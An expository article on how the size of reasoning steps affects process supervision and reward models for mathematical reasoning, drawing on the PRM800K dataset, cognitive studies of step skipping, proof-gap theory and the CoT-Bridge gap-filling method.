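# Step Size in Worked Solutions and Its Effects on Process Supervision

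## What a step is and how process supervision uses it

Process supervision trains AI systems on judgments about the individual steps of their reasoning, rather than on the final answer alone. Most of the research concerns mathematics. A language model writes out its reasoning, a person or another model judges it step by step, and the judgments become training data. Someone first has to decide what counts as one step, and the field has no standard definition.

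A *worked solution* is a problem's solution together with its intermediate reasoning. A *step* is a stretch of a worked solution that a labeller or scoring model treats as one unit. *Step size*, or granularity, is the amount of reasoning in one step, ranging from fine (a little) to coarse (a lot). A *step boundary* is where one step ends and the next begins. A *gap* is reasoning that the writer left out but a reader needs to get from one written step to the next.

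*TRACES* (2026), a paper on stopping a model's reasoning early to save compute, lists four ways to divide reasoning into steps. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work starts a new step at every blank line.

### Five sentences against sixteen steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) released PRM800K in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human judgments on single steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. One problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20. The usual method is to factor both numbers into primes and keep the smaller of the two exponents for each prime, which gives 40,000.

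The dataset holds a human solution of five sentences, which is right, and a model's solution of 16 steps, which ends at 320,000.

| What the argument needs | Human solution | Model's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and plan | Sentence 2, in passing | Steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Prime factors of 200,000 | Sentence 1: 2⁶·5⁵, no working | Step 3: 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴, which is wrong |
| Which primes matter | Sentence 2: 2 and 5, no reason | Step 15 |
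| Power of 2 in 20! | Sentence 3: more than 6, since ten of the numbers are even | Steps 6 to 8: exactly 18 |
| Power of 5 in 20! | Sentence 4: 4, no reason | Step 9: 4, with the multiples 5, 10, 15 and 20 |
| Powers of 3, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 in 20! | Absent | Steps 10 to 12, collected in step 13 |
| Rule of the smaller exponent | Absent | Step 14 |
| Answer | Sentence 5: 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000 | Steps 15 and 16: 2⁹·5⁴ = 320,000 |

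The human writer left several steps to the reader. He or she gave the factorization of 200,000 without deriving it, though one line would have been enough (200,000 = 2·10⁵ = 2·2⁵·5⁵). The writer also didn't explain that only 2 and 5 matter because a common factor cannot contain a prime that 200,000 lacks. The count of four 5s relies on the unstated fact that no number up to 20 is a multiple of 25, and the rule of taking the smaller exponent of each prime is missing. But the writer did see that the exact power of 2 in 20! is irrelevant, since the ten even numbers contribute at least ten 2s and the problem needs only six.

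The model, by contrast, wrote in fine steps but did not put the detail where the risk of error was. Steps 7 and 8 raise the count of 2s from 10 to 18, although 10 would have been enough even for the mistaken 2⁹. Steps 10 to 12 work out the powers of six primes that do not divide 200,000. These steps are correct, but step 15 discards their results. The answer depended on the factorization of 200,000, which got one short line. The model wrote 2⁵·10⁴, but that is 320,000. It carried this error to the end and gave as a common factor a number larger than one of the two it was supposed to divide.

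The counts of five and sixteen depend on formatting as well as reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had trained their model to write each step on a new line, so its solution is easy to split into steps. The human solution is a single paragraph, which a program would count as one step if it split the text at blank lines and as five if it split at full stops.

Where a solution is divided into steps can also change the rating a step gets. At step 3, the PRM800K labeller rated some alternative steps that the model had proposed. One only suggested using a factor tree on 200,000, and the labeller rated it neutral. Another began with that suggestion but went on to make the same false calculation, and the labeller rated it negative. Because no step boundary separated the two parts, the negative label covers the harmless suggestion as well as the false calculation.

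### Judging the answer and judging the steps

*Outcome supervision* trains only on whether a solution's final answer is right. The 16-step solution is labelled "wrong", which doesn't show that it went wrong at step 3. *Process supervision* trains on a judgment of each step. Here the labeller rated steps 1 and 2 neutral (acceptable, but no progress), rated step 3 negative and stopped. Step 3 is the *first error*, the earliest wrong step in the solution.

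Outcome supervision can also accept bad reasoning. A student might count the ten even numbers up to 20 and conclude that 20! contains exactly ten factors of 2. The true count is 18, but the problem needs only six, so the student still arrives at the correct answer, 40,000, and only a check of the steps would reject the solution.

Either kind of supervision can train a *reward model*, a model that scores the work of another model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, set out the two types formally. For a problem p and a solution with steps s₁, …, sₙ, an *outcome reward model* (ORM) returns one number for the whole,

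R(p, s₁, …, sₙ),

while a *process reward model* (PRM) returns n numbers, one after each step:

rᵢ = R(p, s₁, …, sᵢ), for i = 1, …, n.

A *prefix* is the problem plus the solution up to the end of step i. A PRM scores each step given everything before it, so the step boundaries determine which prefixes it has to score.

The standard way to use such a model is *best-of-N*, which means sampling N solutions to the same problem and keeping the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues scored each solution by multiplying their PRM's scores for its steps. A version of that PRM from late in the data collection gave the 16-step solution about 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost any other solution that the PRM rated plausible would have ranked above it. With the finished PRM, best-of-N reached the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, clearly more than with an ORM or a plain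 majority vote over the answers.

A year earlier, process supervision had shown less of an advantage on easier problems. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that process and outcome supervision led to nearly the same rate of wrong final answers on grade-school word problems, but the reasoning differed more. When they trained a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) directly on final answers, at least 12.4% of its right-answer solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 3.8% for their best process-based method. Reward models can also supply the score in reinforcement learning, though Liu and colleagues find the advantage of PRMs over ORMs less clear there than in choosing among finished solutions.

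### The two meanings of a step label

So far, a good label has meant that the step is correct. In much of the literature, it instead means that a model continuing from the step is likely to reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, would reserve "PRM" for models that judge correctness and use "value model" for those that predict future success. In common usage, "PRM" refers to both.

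The second meaning is attractive because a computer can estimate future success using only a known final answer, whereas labeling correctness requires a competent judge for every step. The computer has a model continue from a prefix several times and counts how many of these continuations, called *rollouts*, end correctly. The *success probability* of a prefix is the chance that a given model, continuing from it, reaches the right answer. If k of K rollouts succeed, the estimate is k/K. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MATH-SHEPHERD*, built their training data this way and defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer".

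Step 3 shows how the meanings differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model continues eight times from the end of that step. Seven rollouts keep the false factorization and reach 320,000. The eighth includes a check that the result is larger than 200,000, then goes back and gets 40,000, so the estimate is 1/8. Wang and colleagues describe a soft label, which would record 0.125, and a hard label, which counts a step as good if any rollout succeeds and would therefore add this wrong step to the training data as a good one. A correct step can also get a zero. This would happen to step 2, which contains no mistake, if a model that is weak at factoring continued from it and factored 200,000 incorrectly in all eight rollouts.

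Both failures occur because the success probability of step 3 depends partly on which model continues the solution, while its correctness depends only on the mathematics and what the solution has established so far. Changing the model can therefore change the label even when the text stays the same. This is the central objection to rollout labels in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They compared hard labels from seven models with the human labels in part of PRM800K and found agreement on 61% to 67% of steps, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

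Zhang and colleagues had the same problem at a larger scale. They labelled 860,000 solutions twice, once by rollouts and once by asking a language model to judge each step, and kept only the solutions where both methods put the error in the same place, about 40% of the total. Some of the disagreements must come from mistakes by the judging model, so the figure does not isolate the difference in meaning between the two kinds of label, but it gives an idea of how much data the choice of label can affect.

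The meanings differ more on hard problems. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of success at points along wrong solutions by two small reasoning models, starting with the problem alone. In more than half of these solutions, the estimate was at most 0.1 at every point they checked. The model was unlikely to solve those problems even before it started writing, so a low score on the opening step isn't evidence of an error in that step. The meanings can also differ in long solutions that revise earlier work, where a correctness checker may flag an error that the model later fixes, while the point after which no continuation recovers is elsewhere.

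Older labelling rules did not always keep the meanings separate. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake, which could be either a false statement or a step one would have to undo to reach the solution. Step 3 fits both descriptions, while a true statement that takes the solution in a hopeless direction would fit only the second.

Step size affects these labels. If a model makes an error and corrects it two lines later, a step boundary between the two produces a wrong step followed by a correction, while a boundary after the correction produces one step that ends correctly. If the whole solution is one step, nothing is left to continue, so the success probability is 1 or 0 depending on the answer, and the label is the same as in outcome supervision. A correctness label on that step would still require someone to read the reasoning.

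### The choices in order

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu et al., 2025) describes a loop in which researchers generate step data, train a process reward model (PRM) on it, use the PRM to improve a model, and then use the improved model to generate better data. Step size is relevant at every stage.

A builder who starts from expert solutions like the five sentences above first decides whether to fill in the missing reasoning. Without it, the solutions used for training don't explain why 20! has only four factors of 5. The builder then decides where each step ends, so the same solution can be one step or five, or more if someone writes out the missing reasoning. Next, the builder has the steps labelled by people, by a judging model or by rollouts, and chooses whether the labels represent correctness or success probability. When training the PRM, the builder can keep the small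 steps or merge neighbouring ones. Finally, the builder combines the step scores into one score for the solution, and a rule that multiplies them will treat sixteen steps differently from five.

The last stage is testing, and how PRMs compare depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues compared a PRM trained on human correctness labels with one trained on rollout labels. The PRM trained on human labels was much better at locating first errors, scoring 56.5 out of 100 against 40.1, but slightly worse at choosing among eight finished solutions, where it picked a right answer 64.9% of the time against 65.9%.

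## Why experts leave steps out and how large the gaps are

The gaps in the five-sentence solution for 20! have two likely causes. The writer may have practiced enough to no longer go through the small steps, or may have gone through them and judged that readers could do the same. The written solution looks the same in both cases. The difference matters to anyone who wants to recover the missing reasoning, because writers can restore only the steps they can still spell out.

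### How practice fuses steps

The psychologist John Anderson described the first cause in 1982 as *knowledge compilation*. A beginner holds the rules of a subject as facts, and has to recall each one and work out how to apply it. According to the summary of the theory in *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009), the learner forms *production rules* with practice, which pair a condition with an action and run directly, without first interpreting facts. In *The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills*, Taatgen, Huss and colleagues describe a later version of the theory in which any two rules that a person uses in sequence can combine into one. The new rule includes whatever the person had to recall along the way.

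Take the equation 3x + 7 = 22. A beginner who applies one rule at a time needs six lines.

| Rule | Resulting line |
|---|---|
| 1. If a number is added to the x term, subtract it from both sides | 3x + 7 − 7 = 22 − 7 |
| 2. If a number and its negative stand on one side, delete both | 3x = 22 − 7 |
| 3. If a side has only numbers, work it out | 3x = 15 |
| 4. If a number multiplies x, divide both sides by it | 3x/3 = 15/3 |
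| 5. If the same number multiplies and divides x, delete both | x = 15/3 |
| 6. If a side has only numbers, work it out | x = 5 |

Rule 2 always follows rule 1, so the two fuse into "if ax + b = c, write ax = c − b", which pupils know as moving a number across and changing its sign. Rules 4 and 5 fuse into "if ax = d, write x = d/a". With more practice these also combine, into "if ax + b = c, write x = (c − b)/a", and once the arithmetic is automatic too, the expert reads 3x + 7 = 22 and writes x = 5. On this account, the expert skips 3x = 15 because none of the rules they now use produces that line, not because they thought of it and decided to omit it.

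When the result is wrong, missing steps make the labeller's job harder. If the expert writes only x = 29/3, the labeller has one line to judge and must rebuild most of the six lines to find that the expert added 7 instead of subtracting it.

Theories of skill differ on how much reasoning can disappear at once. Taatgen and colleagues compare three of them. Production compilation, the merging just described, works on individual steps. In Soar, another computer model of human thinking, a mechanism called chunking stores the solution of a whole subtask, which can include several steps, as one rule. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, people store the answers to complete problems, and each time they see a problem they use either the remembered answer or the general method, whichever comes first. If they remember the answer first, they have no working to write down. Practice could therefore leave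 a gap of one line, a whole lemma, or everything between the problem and its answer.

### Skipping on paper and skipping in the head

Stephen Blessing and John Anderson (1996) studied how people learn to skip steps, using an invented task called Symbol Fun that let them control what people knew at the start. Blessing (1996), in *The Use of Prior Knowledge in Learning from Examples*, describes it as a game in which the player manipulates a string of symbols to get a particular one alone on the left of a divider. The rules resemble those of algebra but are not identical. In algebraic notation, a player may turn −x + A = B into −x = B − A and then into x = B + A, whereas real algebra gives x = A − B. Prior knowledge still mattered, since Blessing found that being able to draw on algebra was one of the strongest predictors of success.

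Blessing and Anderson distinguished two kinds of skipping based on what participants said aloud. In *overt* skipping, the solver goes through a step mentally but doesn't write it down, while in *covert* skipping, the solver no longer goes through the step even mentally. Solvers who start with overt skipping may move on to covert skipping as they spend more time on the task.

Written work does not show whether a student has fused two steps or still goes through the middle line mentally, so Blessing and Dronek (2006), in *The Effect of Einstellung on Compositional Processes*, used a timed recognition task. Twenty-six undergraduates solved 96 Symbol Fun problems. Half had to leave out the middle line from the start, and the other half wrote it for the first 48 problems and then had to leave it out. After every 24 problems, the students saw 54 pairs of lines, half of them with a line missing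 in between, and judged whether the second line followed from the first. Students who had fused the steps should handle the pairs with a missing line easily, while those who still went through the middle line mentally should need longer.

Among the students who started skipping late, the performance gap on the pairs with a missing line grew over the experiment and was statistically significant by the end. Blessing and Dronek conclude that these students never skipped the step mentally, even though they had left the line off the page for 48 problems. They attribute this to *Einstellung*, or mental set, in which someone who has drilled the single steps until they are fast gains little from combining them. If that is right, having people write out every line early on may keep the middle steps available for longer. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from 26 students on an artificial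 task and the result only narrowly passed the 5% threshold (F(1,24) = 4.38).

### What geometry experts skip

Koedinger and Anderson (1989), in *Perceptual Chunks in Geometry Problem Solving*, found a pattern in the steps experts leave out, which there would be little reason to expect if practice simply fused whichever rules happened to follow one another. They recorded five people skilled in geometry thinking aloud as they worked on proofs: two mathematics graduate students, two psychology researchers with long experience of the subject and a high-school geometry teacher. Four solved one problem and the fifth solved eight, which gave twelve records.

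In one problem, triangle ABC has a point D on side AC. Angle ADB is a right angle, BD bisects angle ABC, and the task is to prove that D is the midpoint of AC. The written proof takes seven steps. One of the experts had a plan in 13 seconds and mentioned two of those steps.

| Step of the proof | Mentioned while planning |
|---|---|
| AC and BD are perpendicular | Yes |
| Angles ADB and CDB are equal | No |
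| Angles ABD and CBD are equal | No |
| BD is equal to itself | No |
| Triangles ABD and CBD are congruent | Yes |
| AD and DC are equal | No |
| D is the midpoint of AC | No |

He said he was done before he had looked at the goal of the proof. Once he knew the triangles were congruent, he could infer anything about their corresponding sides and angles, so it hardly mattered which fact he had to prove.

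Koedinger and Anderson built a computer model of this kind of planning using *diagram configurations*, familiar figures that an expert recognizes at sight. The model stores a cluster of facts with each figure. For two congruent triangles that share a side, the cluster includes one statement about the whole figure (the triangles are congruent) and five about its parts (two pairs of equal sides and three pairs of equal angles). It also lists six pairs of part-statements, any one of which is enough to prove everything else. In the problem above, the expert had two pairs of equal angles, which is one of the six pairs, so the other three part-statements followed without separate proof. Planning with configurations also shortens the search. For one of the harder problems, Koedinger and Anderson estimated that a systematic search through the ordinary rules of geometry would visit more than a million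 states before finding the shortest proof, which had seven steps. In the space of configurations, the shortest solution had three steps and the search visited at most eight states.

The model predicts that experts will tend to mention statements about whole figures and skip statements about their parts. Across the twelve records, the experts mentioned 32 of 97 proof steps and skipped 65, and the model was right about 80 of the 97. It wrongly predicted that they would mention 14 steps and skip three. A chi-square test put the probability of so close a fit arising by chance below one in a thousand, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the 97 steps as independent, and one person supplied eight of the twelve records. Koedinger and Anderson also based the model on verbal reports, so the agreement partly results from how they built it. Experts may also think of a step without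 mentioning it.

Koedinger and Anderson also had evidence against simple fusing that didn't depend on the count. When the experts wrote out their plans, they could not always fill in the skipped steps immediately. If they had built their large steps by merging small ones, they should still have had the small ones ready, because they need them every time they write up a proof. Fusing would also produce many partly merged rules before it produced one that yielded all five part-statements at once, and Koedinger and Anderson saw no clear way for existing theories to prevent this.

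Each account may explain some cases. Fusing fits the algebra example well because solving an equation mostly means applying the same rules in the same order, while recognition fits geometry, where the problem has a figure to recognize. The difference matters to anyone who asks experts to expand their solutions, because an expert who recognized a configuration may have to work out the small steps from scratch.

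The geometry experts skipped steps while planning but supplied them when they wrote down or explained their solutions afterwards. These later versions followed the rules one by one, as people expect of a geometry proof. The steps a writer includes therefore also depend on what the writer thinks the reader needs.

### What writers leave to their readers

Mathematicians leave gaps in proofs on purpose. *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs* (Fallis, 2003) distinguished three kinds of gap, and *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference* (Hamami, 2014) sets out Fallis's definitions. An *inferential* gap occurs when the argument the mathematician has in mind is not a proof. The false factorization of 200,000 in the model's solution would be an example. An *enthymematic* gap occurs when the mathematician has an argument in mind but does not write all of it down.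 An *untraversed* gap occurs when the mathematician has not tried to check directly that every statement follows from earlier ones by a basic inference.

Readers, including labellers, often cannot tell which kind of gap a solution contains. Suppose a solution states without explanation that 20! has exactly four factors of 5. If the writer checked that no number up to 20 is a multiple of 25, the gap is enthymematic. If the writer only counted the multiples of 5, it is untraversed. Both methods give the correct answer here, but counting the multiples of 5 would give six for 30!, which has seven factors of 5 because 25 contributes two.

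Enthymematic gaps leave out what anyone in the field can reconstruct, which draws attention to the parts of a proof that are new. Autexier, Dietrich and Schiller (2012) similarly say of textbooks, in *Towards an Intelligent Tutor for Mathematical Proofs*, that a proof with every detail is often much too detailed and that conciseness is crucial for getting its idea across. Journal referees limit some gaps, but they may also ask an author to cut detail from the straightforward parts.

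Hamami describes an enthymematic gap as a missing chain of inferences that the author has verified and that people who share the author's background can easily reconstruct. The second condition depends on the audience, which is why Autexier and colleagues find much more detail in introductory textbooks than in advanced ones. Most experts whose solutions are used to train language models did not write them for that purpose.

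Hamami also shows why it is hard to define a gap without reference to an audience. In a formal derivation, every inference follows an explicit logical rule. If a gap is any place where the author has not given a formal derivation, nearly every published proof is full of gaps. If it is a place where no formal derivation exists, almost nothing is a gap. A proof could state the axioms and then immediately the prime number theorem (a deep result about how primes thin out) without having a gap, because a formal derivation connects the two. A compromise would be to count places where no one could *routinely* supply the derivation, but people who formalize mathematics rarely find the work routine. So anyone who wants to measure a gap must first choose what counts as the smallest step.

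### Comparing a text with its formal version

Proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, supply one such choice. The mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who created the early system Automath, noticed that translating careful mathematics into it made the text longer by a roughly constant factor, "something like 10 or 20". Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, turned this observation into a measurement:

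de Bruijn factor = size of the formal version ÷ size of the informal original.

He compresses both files first, so that long variable names and blank space make little difference. The Automath version of Edmund Landau's book on the foundations of arithmetic takes up 155 kilobytes after compression and the original 42, so the factor is 3.7. Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"*, last changed in 2012, lists further cases, among them these:

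| Text | Proof assistant | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landau's book on arithmetic | Automath | 3.7 |
| Section of a paper on finite topology | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Four pages on continuous lattices | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Three pages on infinite series | HOL | 3.7 |
| One page of topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |
| One page of additive number theory | HOL | 0.44 |

Many of the values lie near four, but this is weak evidence that ordinary mathematics omits three-quarters of its reasoning. Wiedijk suspects that people choose texts whose difficulty suits their system, so that the factor comes out at about four. The factor also depends on both the detail in the original and the power of the software. Mizar is a higher-level system than Automath, yet it did little better on the topology paper than Automath did on Landau's book. Wiedijk attributes this to the paper being much looser than the book. Near its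 end, for example, the paper merely states that some facts "are easily derived".

The expansion also depends on what goes into the formal file. Buzzard (2020) points out in *de Bruijn factor of Lean?* that a formalization in Lean, a widely used proof assistant, may include a lot of supporting material that no textbook mentions, or may draw on several books at once. Estimates of the overall expansion vary widely. Neil Tennant, in a remark that appears in the 2018 mailing-list thread *blow-up factor*, put it at roughly 100 to 1,000 times. Estimates may differ partly because people count different things. In Mizar, for example, a proof can cite an earlier theorem by its label without adding the text of that theorem's proof to the file.

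The factor's more basic weakness for process supervision is that it averages over a whole text. Labellers need to know where the enormous leaps are, but a proof with one such leap and many tiny steps can have the same factor as an evenly written one.

### Tutors' judgments of single steps

In 2005, the Dialog project at Saarland University had 37 students work on proofs with what looked like a computer tutor, but four experienced human tutors wrote the replies. The tutors rated each step on whether it was correct and relevant, and whether it was too detailed, appropriate or too coarse-grained. Schiller, Benzmüller and Van de Veire report in *Judging Granularity for Automated Mathematics Teaching* that a session contained about 25 student contributions on average, and the tutors rated fewer than two of them as too detailed or too coarse.

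Schiller and colleagues then tried to predict the ratings from the number of rule applications each step needed. They reconstructed 20 of the steps as formal proofs in two systems and counted the rule applications in each proof. One system was Gentzen's natural deduction, a standard set of logical rules. The other was PSYCOP, a set designed to match how people reason.

| Tutor's rating | Average rules, PSYCOP | Average rules, natural deduction |
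|---|---|---|
| Too detailed | 1.0 | 0 |
| Appropriate | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Too coarse-grained | 11.7 | 10.3 |

The averages are in the expected order, but the counts vary too much to classify a single step by its count. In PSYCOP the standard deviation was 4.9 for appropriate steps and 6.8 for coarse ones, so a step that needs eight rules could easily belong to either group. The "too detailed" row is based on only two steps.

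The gaps are large partly because the rules of natural deduction are much smaller than anything a mathematician would call a step. A textbook takes one step to conclude that a is a member of V from the facts that a is a member of U and every member of U is a member of V. Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller (2008) show in *Proof step analysis for proof tutoring* that this inference takes six rules in natural deduction. They switched to *assertion-level* proofs, in which each inference applies one definition, theorem or lemma. Computing time does not reliably measure step size. For example, an earlier teaching system gave an automatic prover five seconds to confirm each student step, and the prover sometimes accepted seemingly large leaps and failed on seemingly easy ones.

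Assertion-level counts come closer to what tutors do. Schiller and Benzmüller, in *Proof Granularity as an Empirical Problem?*, give an example from the theory of relations. Suppose that x is a parent of z and z teaches y. The student has to turn this around and show that y is taught by a child of x. A mathematician rated three ways of taking the next step:

- Reversing only the first relation (z is a child of x, and z teaches y) uses one definition once. The rating was "too small".
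- Reversing both relations (z is a child of x, and y is taught by z) uses the same definition twice. The rating was "appropriate".
- Going directly to the conclusion adds a further definition, that of a combined relation, and makes three inferences. The rating was "too big".

The students' own steps mostly corresponded to one, two or three such inferences, and very rarely to four or more. But even here the number of inferences didn't determine the rating, since the mathematician in the same study judged other single-inference steps appropriate.

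Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller found several factors that a plain count misses. The tutors never objected when a student applied one definition twice in a single step, but they sometimes objected when a student combined different definitions. They wanted new assumptions stated separately, and they cared whether students named the fact they were using. One tutor rated a student's correct final line too coarse and asked for a simple justification. The student replied that it followed from the definition of the relation product, and the tutor was satisfied even though the student had added no intermediate result.

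Tutors may also disagree about step size. *Granularity Analysis for Mathematical Proofs* modelled the judgments of four experts. The results supported assertion-level proofs as a unit, but also showed that the experts' judgments of step size were somewhat subjective.

### The size of the gaps in the 20! solution

The table below applies an assertion-level count to the human solution for 20!. One move is one use of a definition or theorem, or one piece of arithmetic or counting.

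| Sentence | Moves needed | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 200,000 = 2⁶·5⁵ | Write 200,000 as 2·10⁵; replace 10 by 2·5; apply the power to both factors; add the exponents of 2 | 4 |
| 2. Only 2 and 5 matter | A common factor divides 200,000; unique prime factorization then rules out other primes | 2 |
| 3. 20! has more than six 2s | 20! is the product of 1 to 20; ten of these are even; each even number contains a 2; exponents add up in a product; 10 is more than 6 | 5 |
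| 4. 20! has four 5s | The multiples of 5 are 5, 10, 15 and 20; none is a multiple of 25; the exponents add up to 4 | 3 |
| 5. The answer is 2⁶·5⁴ = 40,000 | Take the smaller exponent of 2; take the smaller exponent of 5; multiply out | 3 |

That makes 17 moves in five sentences, or 3.4 per sentence, which is more than most student steps in the Dialog experiments contained. A tutor would not necessarily reject the solution, because those students were beginners with relations, while readers of competition solutions are familiar with prime factors.

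The totals also depend on the list of permitted moves. If "factor a whole number into primes" is a single move, sentence 1 has a count of 1 and the whole solution has 14 moves. If each prime must be divided out one at a time, sentence 1 has a count of 11 (six divisions by 2 and five by 5) and the whole solution has 24. Counts are useful for comparing steps under the same list, but are of little use when the lists differ.

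In this list, the size of a step is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. Sentence 3 needs the most moves but is easy to follow, because the writer mentions the ten even numbers. Sentence 4 needs fewer moves but is harder to check, because the reader has to think of 25 unprompted.

Counted the same way, the line where the model went wrong, 200,000 = 2⁵·10⁴ = 2⁹·5⁴, also takes four moves, so the 16-step solution is as coarse here as the human one. The last three moves, from 2⁵·10⁴ to 2⁹·5⁴, are correct, so the error is in the first.

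## Filling the gaps before a model is trained on expert solutions

A practised reader can supply most of the 17 moves behind the five sentences on 20!. A language model trained on those sentences learns to write similar ones, whether or not it can make the missing moves. In this kind of training, called *fine-tuning*, an existing model (the student) trains further on chosen examples, here problems with worked solutions, and learns to reproduce them. If someone fills the gaps beforehand, the student can imitate the added lines and a labeller can judge them.

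*Mind the Gap* (2025) tests this idea. One of its examples is a problem about how many throws of two eight-sided dice guarantee that some total comes up twice. The original solution gives the range of totals, 2 to 16, and then the answer, 15 + 1 = 16 throws. It omits the step that counts the totals, 16 − 2 + 1 = 15, which a hurried reader might work out as 16 − 2 = 14.

### How a model learns to find gaps

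A solution can be written as s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is the problem. *Mind the Gap* assumes a function V that is true for two neighbouring steps if the move from one to the next is "sufficiently detailed and logically sound". There is a gap between sₖ and sₖ₊₁ if V(sₖ, sₖ₊₁) is false. Filling it means finding new steps to put between them so that V is true for every neighbouring pair from sₖ to sₖ₊₁.

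The definition doesn't say how much detail is sufficient, which depends on the reader. For training, the team therefore treated the solutions in ScaleQuestMath, a collection of about a million problems generated with small open models, as complete, and made gaps by deleting steps. They split each solution into steps at blank lines and kept the solutions with at least six steps. They deleted one or two steps from solutions with up to ten, and up to three from longer ones. They never deleted the last step, which holds the answer, but they sometimes deleted the first, so that the model would also learn to supply a plan. They left one solution in five whole to teach the model that sometimes nothing is missing.

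This gave 588,000 training examples. The team used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They named the result CoT-Bridge, after "chain of thought", a common term for written-out reasoning. CoT-Bridge takes a solution with numbered steps and returns each missing step, along with the numbers of the two steps it belongs between. A program then inserts the missing step there. CoT-Bridge added just under two steps per solution on average in the two datasets the team filled.

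An earlier method, *MathFimer* (2025), generates a step between every pair of neighbouring steps without first checking for a gap, then discards new steps that are too similar to existing text. When the *Mind the Gap* team inserted a step at every position and discarded none, 79% of the insertions were in places where no step was missing.

Both methods depend on the initial step boundaries. In the one-paragraph solution for 20!, a program that splits at line breaks could insert text only before the paragraph, so the four factors of 5 would stay unexplained unless someone split the paragraph first.

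### What deleting steps does to a student

Before filling any gaps, the team measured the harm gaps can do. They deleted random steps from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems and solutions derived from two older datasets, and fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B on the result. They tested the model every ten training updates on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems.

| Steps deleted per solution | Accuracy after 200 updates (%) | Range over updates 100 to 200 (%) |
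|---|---|---|
| None | 67.63 | 67.63–70.51 |
| 1 | 62.77 | 62.47–66.64 |
| 2 | 60.35 | 48.75–61.79 |
| 3 | 39.80 | 27.45–48.37 |
| All but the last | 13.65 | 13.65–17.66 |

The paper reports an accuracy loss of up to 27.83%, which is the difference in percentage points between no deletions and three deletions at the last test. Ten updates earlier the difference was 41 points, so the exact number means little, but the order of the rows is clear. The runs were also short and, at 128 examples per update, trained the student on only about 6% of the dataset.

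Random deletion is a harsh imitation of how experts skip steps. A student trained on such solutions learns to skip steps at arbitrary places, including calculations it cannot do in one go. Deleting three lines from a short solution may also remove most of the reasoning. A line that an expert left for readers to reconstruct may do less harm than a line deleted at random, but the experiment did not measure this.

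### What filling the gaps gains

The team then used CoT-Bridge to fill gaps in the solutions in MetaMathQA and NuminaMath-CoT, a set of 859,000 problems from exams, competitions and online forums. They fine-tuned two student models on the original and filled versions and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. For comparison, they prompted two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models to fill the gaps without training them for the task.

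| Student and dataset | Original (%) | CoT-Bridge | Untrained 72B model | Untrained 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, NuminaMath | 43.87 | +5.87 | +4.54 | +2.88 |
| Llama3.1-8B, MetaMathQA | 33.09 | +1.35 | −1.98 | −2.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.87 | +3.39 | +1.50 | +0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.55 | +3.36 | +2.27 | +1.49 |

These averages weight each benchmark equally, although one, AMC23, has only 40 problems. The loss of 1.98 points with the untrained 72B model comes entirely from AMC23, where the student fell from 17.5% to 2.5%, or from seven problems to one. On the other five benchmarks, the same fillings raised the average by about 0.6 points. Without AMC23, the Qwen student's gain on NuminaMath drops from 3.39 points to about 1.6, and the Llama student's drops from 5.87 to 3.9.

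Another comparison tested whether the location of the new steps matters, using a variant of CoT-Bridge that added steps at randomly chosen places. With the Qwen student on NuminaMath, this gained only 0.64 points, and lost 0.7 when AMC23 was excluded, so choosing the places clearly helped there. With the Llama student on NuminaMath, much of the improvement on competition problems did not depend on finding the gaps. Random insertion gained more than CoT-Bridge on olympiad problems (4.85 points against 3.55) and nearly as much on AMC23 (13.75 against 15.63).

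Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The team sorted the inserted steps by position, removed one group at a time and retrained the Qwen student. On NuminaMath, removing the insertions from the middle of solutions, 55.5% of the total, lowered the score by 3.41 points. Removing those at the end lowered it by 3.04 points, although they made up only 1.9% of the total and appeared in at most one solution in 27. So few closing remarks are unlikely to account for nearly the whole benefit. More likely, two training runs can differ by a couple of points for reasons unrelated to gaps, in which case the smaller differences in the table are weak evidence that filling gaps has an effect.

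### Whether missing reasoning explains the gains

CoT-Bridge was trained on model-written text with lines deleted, and those gaps may be much easier to spot than an expert's omissions. Deleting a line can leave later lines using a number that no earlier line produced, whereas an expert who skips a line writes the next one to follow smoothly.

The test results suggest that the deleted steps were indeed easy to find. CoT-Bridge located 78.37% of them in held-out solutions, and the true rate is probably higher because the fifth of the solutions with no gap apparently counted as zero. Inserting a step at every position finds every gap, but that method scored only 79.64%. If those solutions did count as zero, CoT-Bridge found about 98% of the gaps in the rest. No comparable figure exists for gaps that experts left.

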